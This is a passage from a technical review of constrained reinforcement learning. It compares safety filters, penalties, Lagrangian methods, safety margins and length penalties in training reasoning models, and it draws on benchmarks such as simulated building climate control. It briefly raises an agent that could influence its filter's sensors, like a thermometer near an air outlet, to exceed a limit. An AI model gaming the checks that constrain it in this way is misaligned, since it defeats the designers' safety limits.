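Several of these repairs bring back the penalty that the hard constraint was supposed to replace. With a filter in place, however, the executed action stays within the limit even if the penalty weight is below the shadow price, so the penalty only has to provide a gradient towards the limit.

For a deterministic policy, the penalty also leaves the best executed actions unchanged, because a policy that relies on corrections can be replaced by one that outputs the corrected actions directly and earns the same reward without the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue similarly that an optimal policy would never propose an action that the filter corrects. They add that the penalty's weight affects the result in practice and that a trained policy is not guaranteed to always propose safe actions.

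For a stochastic policy, the penalty weight matters even in theory. In the small task with the reward 4a − a²/2, the best permitted action is the limit of 1. A Gaussian policy with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would be penalised on half of its draws. With a weight of 10, its mean settles at about 0.8, so the agent gives up reward to avoid harmless corrections. A similar effect may have contributed to the poor results of the penalised A2C agents in navigation, where the best actions also lie at the limit.

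A designer can also omit the penalty. *FAITH* trains its policy with PPO through the filter and adds no safety term to the reward, so the policy's objective never trades safety against return. The policy learns about the filter only from the results of the executed actions. This is more workable with PPO, which samples its actions, than it would be with a deterministic policy. But A2C also samples its actions, and it did very badly on the pendulum without a penalty.

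### Policies that depend on their filter

A policy trained behind a filter may be unsafe without it. If the filter in the small task fails, or someone switches it off to save computing time, a policy whose raw action has drifted to 4,000 will execute 4,000. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it. They do not consider this a problem because they assume the filter stays in place.

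A policy can earn a good return and still depend on the filter to correct its actions. In Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task, a filter placed in the environment without a penalty corrected about 194 actions per run after training. Adding a reward penalty at the largest weight reduced this to 46. The version with the penalty critic had almost the same return as the one with the reward penalty, −44.3 against −42.8, but needed 135 corrections.

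Relaxing the limit can be as disruptive as removing it. If the designer raises the limit in the small task from 1 to 2, a policy with a raw action of 4 immediately executes 2, an action whose consequences it has never experienced. A policy with a raw action of 1 continues to execute 1 until further training changes it. *Turning Safety into Competence* therefore treats using the same filter in training and operation as critical. Its policies learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

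Adding a filter only after training causes the opposite problem. A robot that learned in simulation to drive straight through an obstacle has never learned a way around it. When the filter stops the robot in front of the obstacle, the policy keeps outputting the same forward action, and the robot stays stuck. Walter and colleagues give this as a reason to filter during training, since a policy that relies on unsafe actions can fail completely once a filter forbids them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a milder form called *chattering*, in which the controller keeps pushing against the constraint and the filter keeps stopping it, so the system oscillates. In their test on a real drone, a policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, while one trained with the filter and a penalty on corrections flew more smoothly and accurately.

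Some researchers try to phase the filter out during training so that the final policy can act alone. Penalising corrections helps, but a policy that rarely needs correction can still break the limit without the filter. If its raw actions break the limit on 3% of steps, as with the Frank-Wolfe policy on HalfCheetah, a run of 1,000 steps without the filter would include about 30 violations.

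## How much slack to leave in a permitted band

A designer can set a filter to enforce a looser or tighter limit than the limit they want. In the small task, a designer who wants a ≤ 1 can set the filter to stop actions at 1.1 or at 0.9. Engineers call either gap slack. They also use the word for two arrangements that leave the limit at 1 but sometimes let the agent exceed it.

| Kind of slack | Rule in the small task | What the best policy does |
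|---|---|---|
| Wider band | The filter stops actions at 1.1 | Chooses 1.1 |
| Safety margin | The filter stops actions at 0.9 | Chooses 0.9 |
| Violation allowance | Up to 5% of actions may exceed 1 | Chooses 4 on 5% of steps, otherwise 1 |
| Slack variable | The limit is 1 + ε, and each unit of ε costs ρ | Chooses 1 if ρ is at least 3 |

Widening the limit to 1 + s moves the best action to 1 + s, for any s up to 3, and raises the reward by

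3s − s²/2

A gap of 0.1 gains 0.295 and a gap of 0.5 gains 1.375. A designer who widens the band as a reserve for emergencies should therefore expect the agent to use the reserve on every step. The agent leaves the reserve unused only if the reward doesn't favour actions at the limit. For example, with the reward −(a − 0.5)², a deterministic policy stays at 0.5 wherever the limit is.

A violation allowance caps how often the agent exceeds the limit, but not by how much. On the 5% of steps where it may exceed 1, the agent goes to 4 and gains 4.5 each time, an average of 0.225 over all steps. It also matters which steps share an allowance. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, train language models to finish tasks within a stated budget of steps, tool calls or tokens. Two of their methods permit a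 certain rate of overspending, applied separately to each budget size. With a single pooled rate, a model could exceed the tight budgets often and make up for it by staying within the generous ones.

Slack variables come from model predictive control and serve the same purpose as relaxing the projection when the feasible set is empty. Suppose the machine in the small task needs an action of at least 1.2 on one step. The controller then sets ε to 0.2, incurs a penalty of 0.2ρ and continues. On all other steps ε stays at zero, provided ρ is above the shadow price. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) applies the theory of exact penalties to this choice of ρ. With a lower ρ, the limit becomes an ordinary penalised constraint. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a large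 ρ may be detrimental, which is a reason not to set it far above the shadow price. Designers usually soften only limits on outcomes in this way, because a motor can't exceed its maximum torque, whatever the penalty.

### What a safety margin costs

Suppose the agent in the small task executes 1 − m, but the machine carries out the action with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.05. Without a margin, half of the outcomes exceed 1. With a margin, the reward is about

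3.5 − 3m − m²/2

and the share of violations depends on how many standard deviations fit into m. The table assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Share of steps over the limit | Margin m | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3.50 |
| 5% | 0.082 | 3.25 |
| 1% | 0.116 | 3.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.155 | 3.02 |
| 0.0001% | 0.238 | 2.76 |

Keeping violations to 0.1% reduces the reward by almost 14%, which is worthwhile only if violations do enough harm. At a margin of 0.155, increasing the margin slightly would lose as much reward as it saves in harm if each violation does harm equal to about 47 units of reward. At a margin of 0.116, this break-even harm is about 6 units.

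The share per step can understate the risk in a long run. At 0.1% per step, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one violation. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, the designer needs the margin in the last row of the table. This thousandfold reduction in violations per step adds only 0.27 to the cost, but that figure assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare. If a valve sticks once in 1,000 steps and causes an error of 0.5, none of these margins covers it.

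Making the machine more accurate may be better than widening the margin. If the standard deviation of its error falls to 0.025, a margin of 0.077 keeps violations to 0.1% and the reward rises from 3.02 to about 3.26. If the designer knows that no error can exceed 0.1, a margin of 0.1 prevents all violations and the reward is still about 3.2.

All of these figures are based on an error that does not depend on the agent's actions. If the agent can influence the filter's sensors, as with the thermometer next to the air outlet, the margin has to cover the largest error the agent can produce, however rare that error was in the designer's data. If that largest error is 0.2, the reward falls to 2.88.

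### Margins that grow over a plan

Control engineers call the systematic use of such margins *constraint tightening*. A robust predictive controller plans with a model that has no disturbances, and compensates by holding the plan to stricter limits than the real ones. If the disturbances are bounded and the margins are large enough, the system stays within the real limits under every possible disturbance.

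The standard way to compute the stricter set is the *Pontryagin difference*. From a permitted set X and a set F of possible errors, it forms

X ⊖ F = the points x for which x + f lies in X for every f in F

If the permitted band X runs from 0 to 1 and errors reach 0.1 in either direction, the tightened band runs from 0.1 to 0.9. If errors reach 0.6, no point is left, so a margin meant to make the system safer can produce an empty feasible set.

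Errors also build up over the steps of a plan, so later steps need larger margins. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies constraint tightening to a two-wheeled robot that balances like an inverted pendulum. Its margins follow the rule

δᵢ₊₁ = 0.815·δᵢ + δ₁

where δ₁ is the margin for one step of disturbance. The factor of 0.815 reflects the controller's corrections along the way, which shrink old errors while new ones arrive. The margin is 1.8 times δ₁ at the second step and 4.7 times δ₁ at the tenth, and it never exceeds 5.4 times δ₁. Without any correction, the factor would be 1 and the tenth margin would be 10 times δ₁. Even the smaller growth can be too much for a narrow band. With a band from 0 to 1 and δ₁ = 0.1, the tenth step of the plan has to stay between 0.47 and 0.53, and by the thirteenth nothing is left.

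The same controller also has slack variables, with a penalty parameter of 10,000. These work in the opposite direction to the tightening, which moves the planned limit inwards. They let the plan cross that limit temporarily when there is no other way. If the plan exceeds a tightened limit by less than the margin, the robot may still stay within the real limit, because disturbances are seldom as bad as the worst case.

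*Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (2025) notes that tightening the constraints usually harms performance, so it looks for the smallest margins that still guarantee the system stays within the real limits under all bounded noise. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) minimises the margins before operation because smaller margins enlarge the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the controller can bring the system to its target.

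A conservative set of permitted actions can limit how well a learned policy performs. In *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for the inverters that feed solar power into a simulated electricity grid. It had to keep voltages within bounds while discarding as little renewable energy as possible. Because the true set of safe actions is complicated, they projected the controller's actions onto a simpler, conservative set. The controller started untrained and respected the voltage limits on every one of more than half a million steps, whereas a common rule-based strategy had 22% over-voltage violations. After a simulated day of learning, the controller did as well as the conservative set allows. Further training could not reduce any remaining waste caused by the gap between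 that set and the true limits.

### What a wider band does for learning

A wider band makes an empty feasible set less likely and preserves more of the learning signal. For a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the reward −(a − 0.5)², clipping actions at 1 raises the best mean from 0.5, the action the designer wants, to 0.76. Clipping at 1.5 raises it only to 0.53.

The difference is much larger for a policy that has drifted outward. At a mean of 3, raising the limit from 1 to 2 makes the gradient more than 2,000 times as large, because one draw in 44 now falls inside the band. In simulation, where violations do no harm, a designer could train with the wider limit first and tighten it later. The policy then needs further training under the final limit, as with any filter that changes between training and operation.

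Lamb and colleagues tested something similar. One method cut off each training run at the budget. Another let the run continue past the budget but then gave it no reward, even if the model solved the task. Averaged over eight experiments, the method with the cut-off fell 7.56 percentage points short of the best method at each budget, and the one without it fell 3.33 points short, although an over-budget solution counted as a failure in both cases. When a run continues, the model can learn which later actions were part of an over-budget attempt, while a cut-off removes those actions from training. Training was faster with the cut-off because the model generated less text.

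A third argument for a wider band is that conditions change, including the agent's own abilities, so a limit that suits the agent at the start of training can hold it back later. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral gave better answers to mathematical and programming problems as its reasoning grew longer. To keep the length from stagnating, the developers raised the length allowed without a penalty from about 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and later to 32,000.

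### Length limits with a graded zone

Developers of reasoning models often combine a hard limit on length with a penalty that begins before it. The hard limit is there because memory and computing time are finite. But a response cut off at the limit has no final answer, so it gets the same low reward whether or not its reasoning was sound. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system developed at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that these rewards add noise and can disrupt training.

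*DAPO* sets the cut-off at 20,480 tokens. A response of up to 16,384 tokens incurs no deduction. Over the next 4,096 tokens the deduction grows in proportion to the length:

deduction = (length − 16,384)/4,096

The deduction reaches 1 at the cut-off. Before the deduction, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer halfway through the zone earns 0.5. Even just below the cut-off, a correct answer earns slightly more than 0, which is better than a short wrong answer, so the deduction discourages length without making it worthwhile to give up.

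Later systems kept the shape of the penalty but changed the numbers. *ReSPO* (2026) sets the cut-off at 8,192 tokens and uses the upper half of that length as the zone. *Magistral* deducts at most 0.1, while a correct answer earns 0.9 more than a wrong answer in the right format. The last column of the table divides the full deduction by the extra reward for a correct answer, which gives the increase in the chance of a correct answer that would justify using the whole zone.

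| System | Free length in tokens | Full deduction | Rise that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 16,384 | 1 | 50 percentage points |
| *ReSPO* | 4,096 | 1 | 50 percentage points |
| *Magistral* | about 16,000, later 32,000 | 0.1 | 11 percentage points |

In *Magistral*, the zone works mainly as a warning that the cut-off is near, while in the other two systems it penalises length substantially.

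The evidence that a graded zone improves results is mixed. *DAPO* adds techniques one at a time and reports the score after each on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Leaving cut-off responses out of the updates raised the score from 30% to 36%, changing the algorithm's own clipping raised it to 38%, and adding the graded zone raised it to 41%. Two further changes brought it to 42% and then 50%. The competition has 30 problems, so the graded zone's gain of 3 percentage points corresponds to about one problem, and the gain might have been different if the techniques had been added in another order.

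*VL Norm* (2025), which proposes a competing method, found that neither the graded zone nor leaving out cut-off responses helped a small model on a number puzzle. A zone of 2,048 tokens produced the shortest responses, which limited exploration and performance. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which trained a medical model, compared starting the deductions at a quarter and at half of the maximum length. The final lengths were nearly the same, although the earlier start needed more training steps. The penalty stabilised training for roughly the first 150 steps but later began to suppress reasoning that the answers needed.

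The position of the penalty zone matters at least as much as its slope. Lamb and colleagues adapted the *DAPO* penalty so that deductions begin at the budget and reach their maximum of 0.5 at twice the budget. A model then earns 0.75 for solving a task with one and a half times its budget, but 0 for failing within the budget. This encourages the model to use the extra length, just as the agent in the small task uses every widening of its limit. This version had the largest shortfall of the ten they ranked, 14.01 percentage points. The result is weak evidence about the original penalty, which lies entirely below a hard cut-off.

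The method with the smallest shortfall, 2.92 points, adds a learned penalty for each violation to the same graded penalty. Its lead over the simpler method, which fell short by 3.33 points, may be due to chance, because Lamb and colleagues used a single training run for most comparisons. Every trained model sometimes exceeded its budget, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still requires a cut-off in operation.

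### Policies that keep their distance

A penalty that begins before the limit can also create a safety margin without moving the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object that Lagrangian methods react only after a violation. They use an extended version of the logarithmic barrier instead. If g is the cost minus its limit, the penalty is

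−log(−g)/τ for g ≤ −1/τ²

and beyond that point it continues as a straight line with a slope of τ. The line keeps the gradient finite when the agent crosses the limit, where a pure logarithm would not be defined.

In the small task, g is a − 1. With τ = 10, the agent stops at 0.967, as with the plain barrier, and with τ = 5 it stops at 0.935. These margins reduce the reward by 0.099 and 0.198. Both losses are just under the bound of 1/τ that Yang and colleagues derive for one constraint, ignoring the exploration bonus they add. With τ = 2, however, the agent goes to 2. The slope of the penalty cannot exceed τ, so the barrier holds only if τ is above the shadow price. In Yang and colleagues' method, g measures the expected cost over a run, so the margin applies only to the average. They report more stable training and fewer violations.

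*Viability of Future Actions* obtains a distance from the boundary in a less direct way. Its agents maximise

return + α × entropy

where entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. The factor α is called the temperature. If n safe actions are available in a state, a safe policy can have an entropy of at most ln n there. On a grid where an agent can move in four directions, this maximum is 1.39. Next to a cliff, only three directions are safe and the maximum falls to 1.10. Each step along the edge therefore forfeits up to 0.29α, and states that lead to the edge lose some of their value too. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely path moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the goal.

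Temperature affects the most likely action only if there are later steps. In the one-step small task with a hard limit at 1, a temperature of 0.3 spreads the actions, putting their average about 0.1 below the limit. But the most likely action is still exactly 1, because there is no later state in which the agent could run out of options.

*Viability of Future Actions* tests the idea on a simulated pendulum that earns the most reward for leaning at 40°, an angle at which the motor is too weak to hold it. Leaning beyond 90° incurs a penalty of 90. Agents trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright and, when they took their most likely actions, withstood considerably stronger noise than in training. A one-legged hopping robot also became more robust but moved more slowly. At high temperatures, some training runs ended with a robot that stood still.

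Using the temperature to set a margin has two drawbacks. A high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty meant to keep the agent safe, so the designer has to raise both together. There is also no known way to convert a temperature into a distance or a probability of violation, as there is for the margins in robust control. The paper suggests that the effect may amount to "soft constraints tightening", but leaves this hypothesis to future work. For now, a designer can only train at several temperatures and measure the result.

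### Reading the logs

A designer can often tell from a system's logs whether the band is too wide or too narrow. The logs need to include the raw action, the executed action, the measured outcome and the filter's feasible set at each step.

The share of steps at the edge of the band shows how strongly the reward favours actions beyond the limit. If the share is high, the agent will use any extra room, so the designer should widen the band only if it is acceptable for the agent to operate permanently at the new edge. If the share is low, leaving a margin has little downside. For a stochastic policy, the designer should check the mean as well as the sampled actions, because noise alone can put many executed actions at the edge.

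The designer can estimate the value of slack by tightening the limit slightly and letting the policy adapt. The reward lost per unit of tightening estimates the shadow price, without the risk of loosening the limit.

The size of the filter's corrections helps to separate noise from drift. Many small corrections while the mean action stays inside the band suggest that exploration noise is hitting the limit, and a slightly wider band or less noise would help. Corrections that keep growing suggest that the raw action is drifting outward. If it has reached 4,000, raising the limit from 1 to 1.5 does not improve the learning signal, and the policy needs one of the repairs for clipping or projection.

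Neither measure shows whether the margin is large enough. To check that, the designer has to compare the model's predicted outcome for each executed action with the measured one. Confirming a violation rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 steps without a violation. These steps should come from the trained policy, because a policy that has learned to exploit a model error visits different states from the policy that collected the original data. If violations cluster in a few situations, widening the margin only in those situations restricts the policy less than widening it everywhere.

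When the feasible set is empty at some steps, the designer can recompute it for each of those steps without the safety margin. If permitted actions then appear, the margin caused the problem, and a smaller margin or a slack variable can fix it. If the set is still empty, the system cannot meet the limit from that state. Chen, Donti and colleagues encountered this second case when they applied their method to heating a building. Their controller largely kept the temperature within the comfort band, except when the heating was at the end of its range. A smaller margin would not have helped then, but starting to heat earlier or installing a stronger heater might have.

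## The two treatments compared on the same task

Most experiments that compare hard constraints with penalties also change the algorithm, the model or the agent's information. Chen and colleagues kept these fixed and imposed the same comfort requirement on the same simulated buildings, both as a penalty and as a hard constraint. They compared the two treatments first in controllers that plan with a model and then in controllers that learn.

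### A comfort band in simulated buildings

Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, set out a competition in which one program has to heat, cool and ventilate buildings it has never encountered. Every five minutes for 30 simulated days, the program chooses settings for the whole building, such as the temperature of the supplied air, and the positions of an air damper and a heating valve in each zone. At each step the score deducts

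0.6 × comfort loss + 0.2 × energy cost + 0.2 × carbon emissions

Comfort loss is zero while every occupied zone is within its temperature band. It grows in proportion to the deviation up to 5 °C outside the band and quadratically beyond that, and zones with more people count for more. The loss represents lost work. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, cites research in which office workers' performance rose up to about 21–22 °C and fell above 23–24 °C. Unlike the competition's formula, that benchmark capped the loss in each zone, so once a room was unbearably cold, letting it get colder added almost nothing to the loss.

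The competition uses both treatments. It penalises discomfort, and the simulator keeps every damper at least 10% open whatever the program chooses, so no program can save energy by shutting off the air.

Chen and colleagues treated the comfort band as the requirement, and energy and carbon as quantities to minimise. They used a heat balance to convert the band into a limit on airflow and heat, and their software kept re-estimating each zone's drift and response to heating.

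### Planning with a penalty or a limit

Both planners look one step ahead and choose the action with the lowest predicted cost. The hard version considers only actions predicted to keep every zone within its band. If there are none, it minimises the violation first and the cost second. The soft version considers all actions and adds a penalty to the cost of each, equal to w times the predicted deviation summed over the zones. Both planners use the same model, solver, candidate settings, and fixed rules for night-time temperatures and morning warm-up.

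Chen and colleagues ran them on the competition's 30 training scenarios (six buildings in five climates) and on 48 new buildings. The table gives the average loss per step in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

| Planner | Training scenarios | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Penalty, w = 100,000 | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
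| Penalty, w = 10,000 | 8.48 (0.16) | 11.49 (1.10) |
| Penalty, w = 3,000 | 9.14 (1.04) | 52.97 (44.75) |
| Penalty, w = 1,000 | 142.2 (137.5) | 630.9 (629.0) |

The largest penalty weight had the same effect as the hard constraint on both sets of buildings, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. Even the hard constraint left some discomfort, because it applies to the predicted temperature, not the actual one, and the comfort band sometimes cannot be reached.

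The runs also give an estimate of the shadow price. On the training scenarios, lowering w from 10,000 to 3,000 increased the comfort loss, before the score's weighting, by about 1.47 thousandths and saved 0.22 thousandths in energy and carbon. Each unit of comfort loss therefore saved about 0.15. The score deducts 0.6 per unit, or 3.9 times as much, so meeting the requirement gained much more in comfort than it lost in energy and carbon. The 0.15 is an average over a range of violations, so it can differ from the shadow price at the limit. In the small task, comparing the rewards at 1 and at 2 in the same way gives a shadow price of 2.5 instead of 3.

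A designer tuning the penalty on the training scenarios would have picked a weight of 10,000, which beat the hard constraint there by 0.2%. On the new buildings, the same weight was 3.9% worse than the hard constraint. Its loss was more than 1% higher than the hard constraint's in only 6 of the 48 buildings. The gap was 11.6% in Phoenix and 4.9% in Minneapolis, but there was no gap in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shadow price that varies with the building and the climate.

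The failure came from tuning the weight too closely, not from using a penalty. A weight of 100,000 lost nothing on either set. It also avoided the trouble that large weights cause in gradient ascent, because the planner solves a small problem exactly at each step. On the competition's hidden test buildings, even the tuned weight did as well as the hard constraint, scoring 0.01184 against 0.01185.

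The ranking reversed when comfort counted for less in the score. Chen and colleagues rescored the training runs with lower comfort weights, which is valid because neither planner uses the score to choose its actions. At a comfort weight of 0.06, the planner with w = 3,000 did 1.8% better than the hard constraint. At 0.006, the planner with w = 1,000 did 28% better, but that weight counts discomfort at a hundredth of what the competition deducts, and the planner had almost stopped keeping to the comfort band. The ranking changed at a weight of about 0.15, the estimated shadow price. Below that weight, meeting the hard constraint costs more than the comfort is worth.

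### Three ways to train the same policy

For the learned controllers, Chen and colleagues used PPO. One small network, shared by all zones, chose each zone's airflow and heat, while the planner's search chose the settings for the whole building. The network's inputs included the temperature shortfall and excess that the heat balance predicted, so every learner had the same information. They compared three treatments:

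- *Fixed penalty:* the reward was the competition's score.
- *Lagrangian:* a multiplier scaled the comfort term. It started at 1 and rose whenever the weighted comfort loss averaged more than 0.0003 per step.
- *Projection:* a filter in the environment kept each zone's predicted temperature within its band, and the reward was again the competition's score.

They tested the policies for one simulated week on each of four combinations of building and climate held out of training. The table again gives the loss per step in thousandths, with the comfort part in brackets. The first three rows are averages over three runs, and the last two are averages over two longer runs.

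| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The projected policy kept its comfort loss at about 0.00014 per step from the first test onward. At that first test, the two penalised policies had roughly 150 times as much comfort loss, which largely explains the projected policy's early lead in total loss. At 400,000 steps, energy and carbon contributed between 0.0436 and 0.0444 to the loss under all three treatments, so by then the projected policy was ahead only on comfort.

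After about 1.3 million steps, the projected policy began to worsen. Its comfort loss did not change, but its energy and carbon loss rose from 0.040 to 0.057, while that of both penalised policies fell to about 0.026. The decline occurred in both long runs and also appeared in the training data, so the test buildings did not cause it. Chen and colleagues had restarted the optimiser at 1.2 million steps, but the decline set in gradually rather than at the restart. Increased exploration did not cause it either, since the policy's spread kept shrinking. They have not found the cause, but one candidate is action aliasing, because PPO gives credit to the raw action while the building responds to the projected one.

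The Lagrangian policy finished with the lowest total loss, 0.028 per step against 0.057 for projection. Its loss was lower in both runs, at 0.021 and 0.035 against 0.056 and 0.058. But it did not meet the requirement, because its comfort loss in the final test was about 12 times that of the projected policy and five times the threshold it had trained towards. By then the multiplier had reached 61 in one run and 50 in the other, which made the effective comfort weight at least 30, about 200 times the estimated shadow price. The multiplier had kept rising because the training loss fell below the threshold only when the simulated building was almost empty.

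The fixed penalty shows most clearly that an adequate weight is not enough for learning. The comfort weight of 0.6 was well above the shadow price, so the best policy under this reward also meets the requirement, but PPO did not find it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reward was too coarse, because all zones share one number at each step. If 20 independent copies of the small task shared a summed reward, the variation from the other 19 copies would be more than four times as large as the variation from a copy's own action.

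A rising multiplier does not help the network tell the zones apart, but it gives comfort more weight in the signal relative to energy. A fixed weight 20 or 50 times as large might have had the same effect. None of the three learners had such a weight, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of an adaptive penalty from that of a heavy one.

All these results come from one simulator, and the most striking come from two runs per treatment. Chen and colleagues add that the Lagrangian results depend on the chosen threshold and step size. The choice between planning and learning mattered more than the treatment of comfort. On the hidden buildings, the learned policies had losses of 0.0585 with the fixed penalty, 0.0499 with projection and 0.0354 with the Lagrangian after 1.2 million steps. The lowest of these is about three times the loss of either planner.

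### Thirteen ways to enforce a limit on the action

The benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues is broader, but it compares only methods that enforce the limit on the executed action. Its 13 methods differ only in how the agent learns with that limit in place. In the tasks, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target and three simulated robots run, hop or walk. Kasaura and colleagues put 12 different limits on the motors, such as a cap on total power, and trained each applicable method ten times under each limit.

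Nine of the methods build on TD3 and four on soft actor-critic (SAC). The table gives average rewards under three of the limits.

| Method | Running, power limit | Hopping, power and torque limits | Walking, power and torque limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, critic trained on executed actions | 6,062 | 987 | 856 |
| TD3, filter in environment | 8,255 | 3,179 | 3,959 |
| The same with a penalty | 8,475 | 3,261 | 4,102 |
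| TD3, Frank-Wolfe | 6,213 | 1,785 | 3,408 |
| TD3, α-projection | 9,165 | 3,260 | 3,377 |
| TD3, radial squashing | 8,736 | 3,251 | 3,467 |
| SAC, filter in environment | 9,448 | 3,257 | 3,828 |
| The same with a penalty | 9,973 | 2,992 | 4,127 |

Kasaura and colleagues recommend SAC with a filter in the environment as a first choice, with or without a penalty on infeasible raw actions. Both versions ranked among the top three under most limits and are easy to program. Adding the penalty raised the average reward under 10 of the 12 limits for TD3 and 9 of the 12 for SAC, although many of the gains were within the margin of error. Differentiable solver layers took much longer to run and did no better than the simpler methods. The two ray-based mappings were alternatives that needed less computation, but radial squashing with SAC did poorly under two of the limits on the arm. Kasaura and colleagues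 leave the reasons to future work.

The running task has the same power limit as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where the Frank-Wolfe method got more than twice the reward of plain projection. Here the method beat the same kind of baseline, with a critic trained only on executed actions, by 2.5%. A filter in the environment beat both by a wide margin. Much of the original advantage therefore seems to have come from the weak baseline and the older training algorithm.

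### Other direct comparisons

Several later studies compare a penalty with an enforced limit. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) applies the same safety test both ways. Its agent balances a system and decides how long to wait before the next correction. Longer waits reduce communication but give errors more time to grow. Both versions predict the state at the end of the wait. If the predicted state is unsafe, the hard version switches to a standard backup controller and cuts the wait to its minimum, while the soft version only applies a Lagrangian penalty.

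On a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor, the penalised agents chose waits 21% to 52% shorter than those of the hard-constrained agents, and their violation rate reached 35% on the quadrotor. These figures come from the best policy saved during training, and the final policies were worse. On the pendulum, the final violation rate averaged 43% with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which suggests that some runs violated the limit almost constantly and others hardly at all. Haroon and colleagues argue that the override lets the agent commit to long waits without hedging. However, the hard version also included a penalty, which reduced the reward by 100 at every override.

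On a more realistic quadrotor with 12 state variables, the difference disappeared. The penalised agent had no violations and waited 0.31 seconds on average, against 0.30 for the agent with the override. Haroon and colleagues think SAC's reward for randomness kept the policy away from the limit. They had used a different algorithm for the penalised agents on the three smaller systems, so the change of algorithm may explain the tie better than the change of system does.

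*FAITH* compares its learned filter with a reward penalty, a Lagrangian method and a method that alternates between raising the reward and reducing violations. In one test, a point on a line has to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away. When the starting state allowed a safe run, the filtered agent never broke the limit and earned the highest return of the safe methods. When a violation was inevitable, a penalty with a weight of 100 kept it as small as the filter did. The filter also needed a heavy penalty in its own training. With a quarter of the usual maximum weight, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 0.01%.

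Two studies of filters that limit the probability of a violation found that Lagrangian learners can fail altogether. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Lagrangian version of PPO did not converge within a million steps on any of six small tasks, probably because its multiplier adjusted too slowly. The researchers had already loosened the limit because the method struggled with strict ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports a failure caused by the multiplier adjusting too quickly. The return on a large map fell from 0.607 to zero as the multiplier's step size rose from 0.01 to 0.15. Both comparisons used three runs.

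A better-designed penalty can also beat a standard constrained method. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to navigate around obstacles. The usual cost signal is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so an agent has to collide many times to learn which states are dangerous. Their software instead samples states around a dangerous one and deducts from the reward the share of them in which the policy would choose the dangerous action. Agents with this penalty performed better and entered fewer unsafe states than agents with the usual cost signal, including Lagrangian ones. None of the methods compared enforced a hard limit, so the result is about how informative a penalty is.

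### Why the results differ

The direct comparisons consistently found that enforcing the limit in software, where possible, reduced violations from the start, and that penalised learners depended heavily on a weight, a threshold or a step size. The studies differ on which treatment ends with the higher reward, partly because of how they report reward.

Kasaura and colleagues report the reward of the best policy in each run, and Haroon and colleagues mainly use the best saved policy, so their figures would not show a late decline. Chen and colleagues also report results from the end of training, which show a clear decline. If they had stopped at 1.2 million steps, the Lagrangian and projected learners would have been almost level. A designer who tests policies regularly and keeps the best one would avoid most of the damage from the decline but would not remove its cause.

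The relation between the reward and the limit also matters. In the balancing tasks of Haroon and colleagues, the safest place is also where the agent earns most of its stability reward. Markgraf and colleagues make the same observation about their pendulum and quadrotor. Once a policy works well in these tasks, a filter seldom needs to correct it. In a building on a cold day, the cheapest permitted action is exactly at the edge of the comfort band, so a filter may have to intervene throughout training. That would expose PPO to far more aliasing, but nobody has tested whether this explains the deterioration.

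The harm from a small violation also differs. When a room is half a degree too cold, the energy saved can make up for the small loss of comfort in the score, whereas a pendulum that falls ends the run. The Lagrangian policy could therefore win Chen and colleagues' comparison while breaking the requirement more often, which it could not do if the score treated every violation as a failure.

### Choosing a treatment

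The choice depends mostly on whether the requirement is negotiable. A hard constraint suits a contractual temperature band or a motor's maximum torque, where the designer would not accept a violation for any amount of reward. If the band is only a preference, the designer should estimate the harm of a violation in units of reward and compare it with the shadow price, which can be estimated from a few planning runs with different penalty weights. If the harm is less than the shadow price, a penalty equal to the harm gives a better result than a hard constraint.

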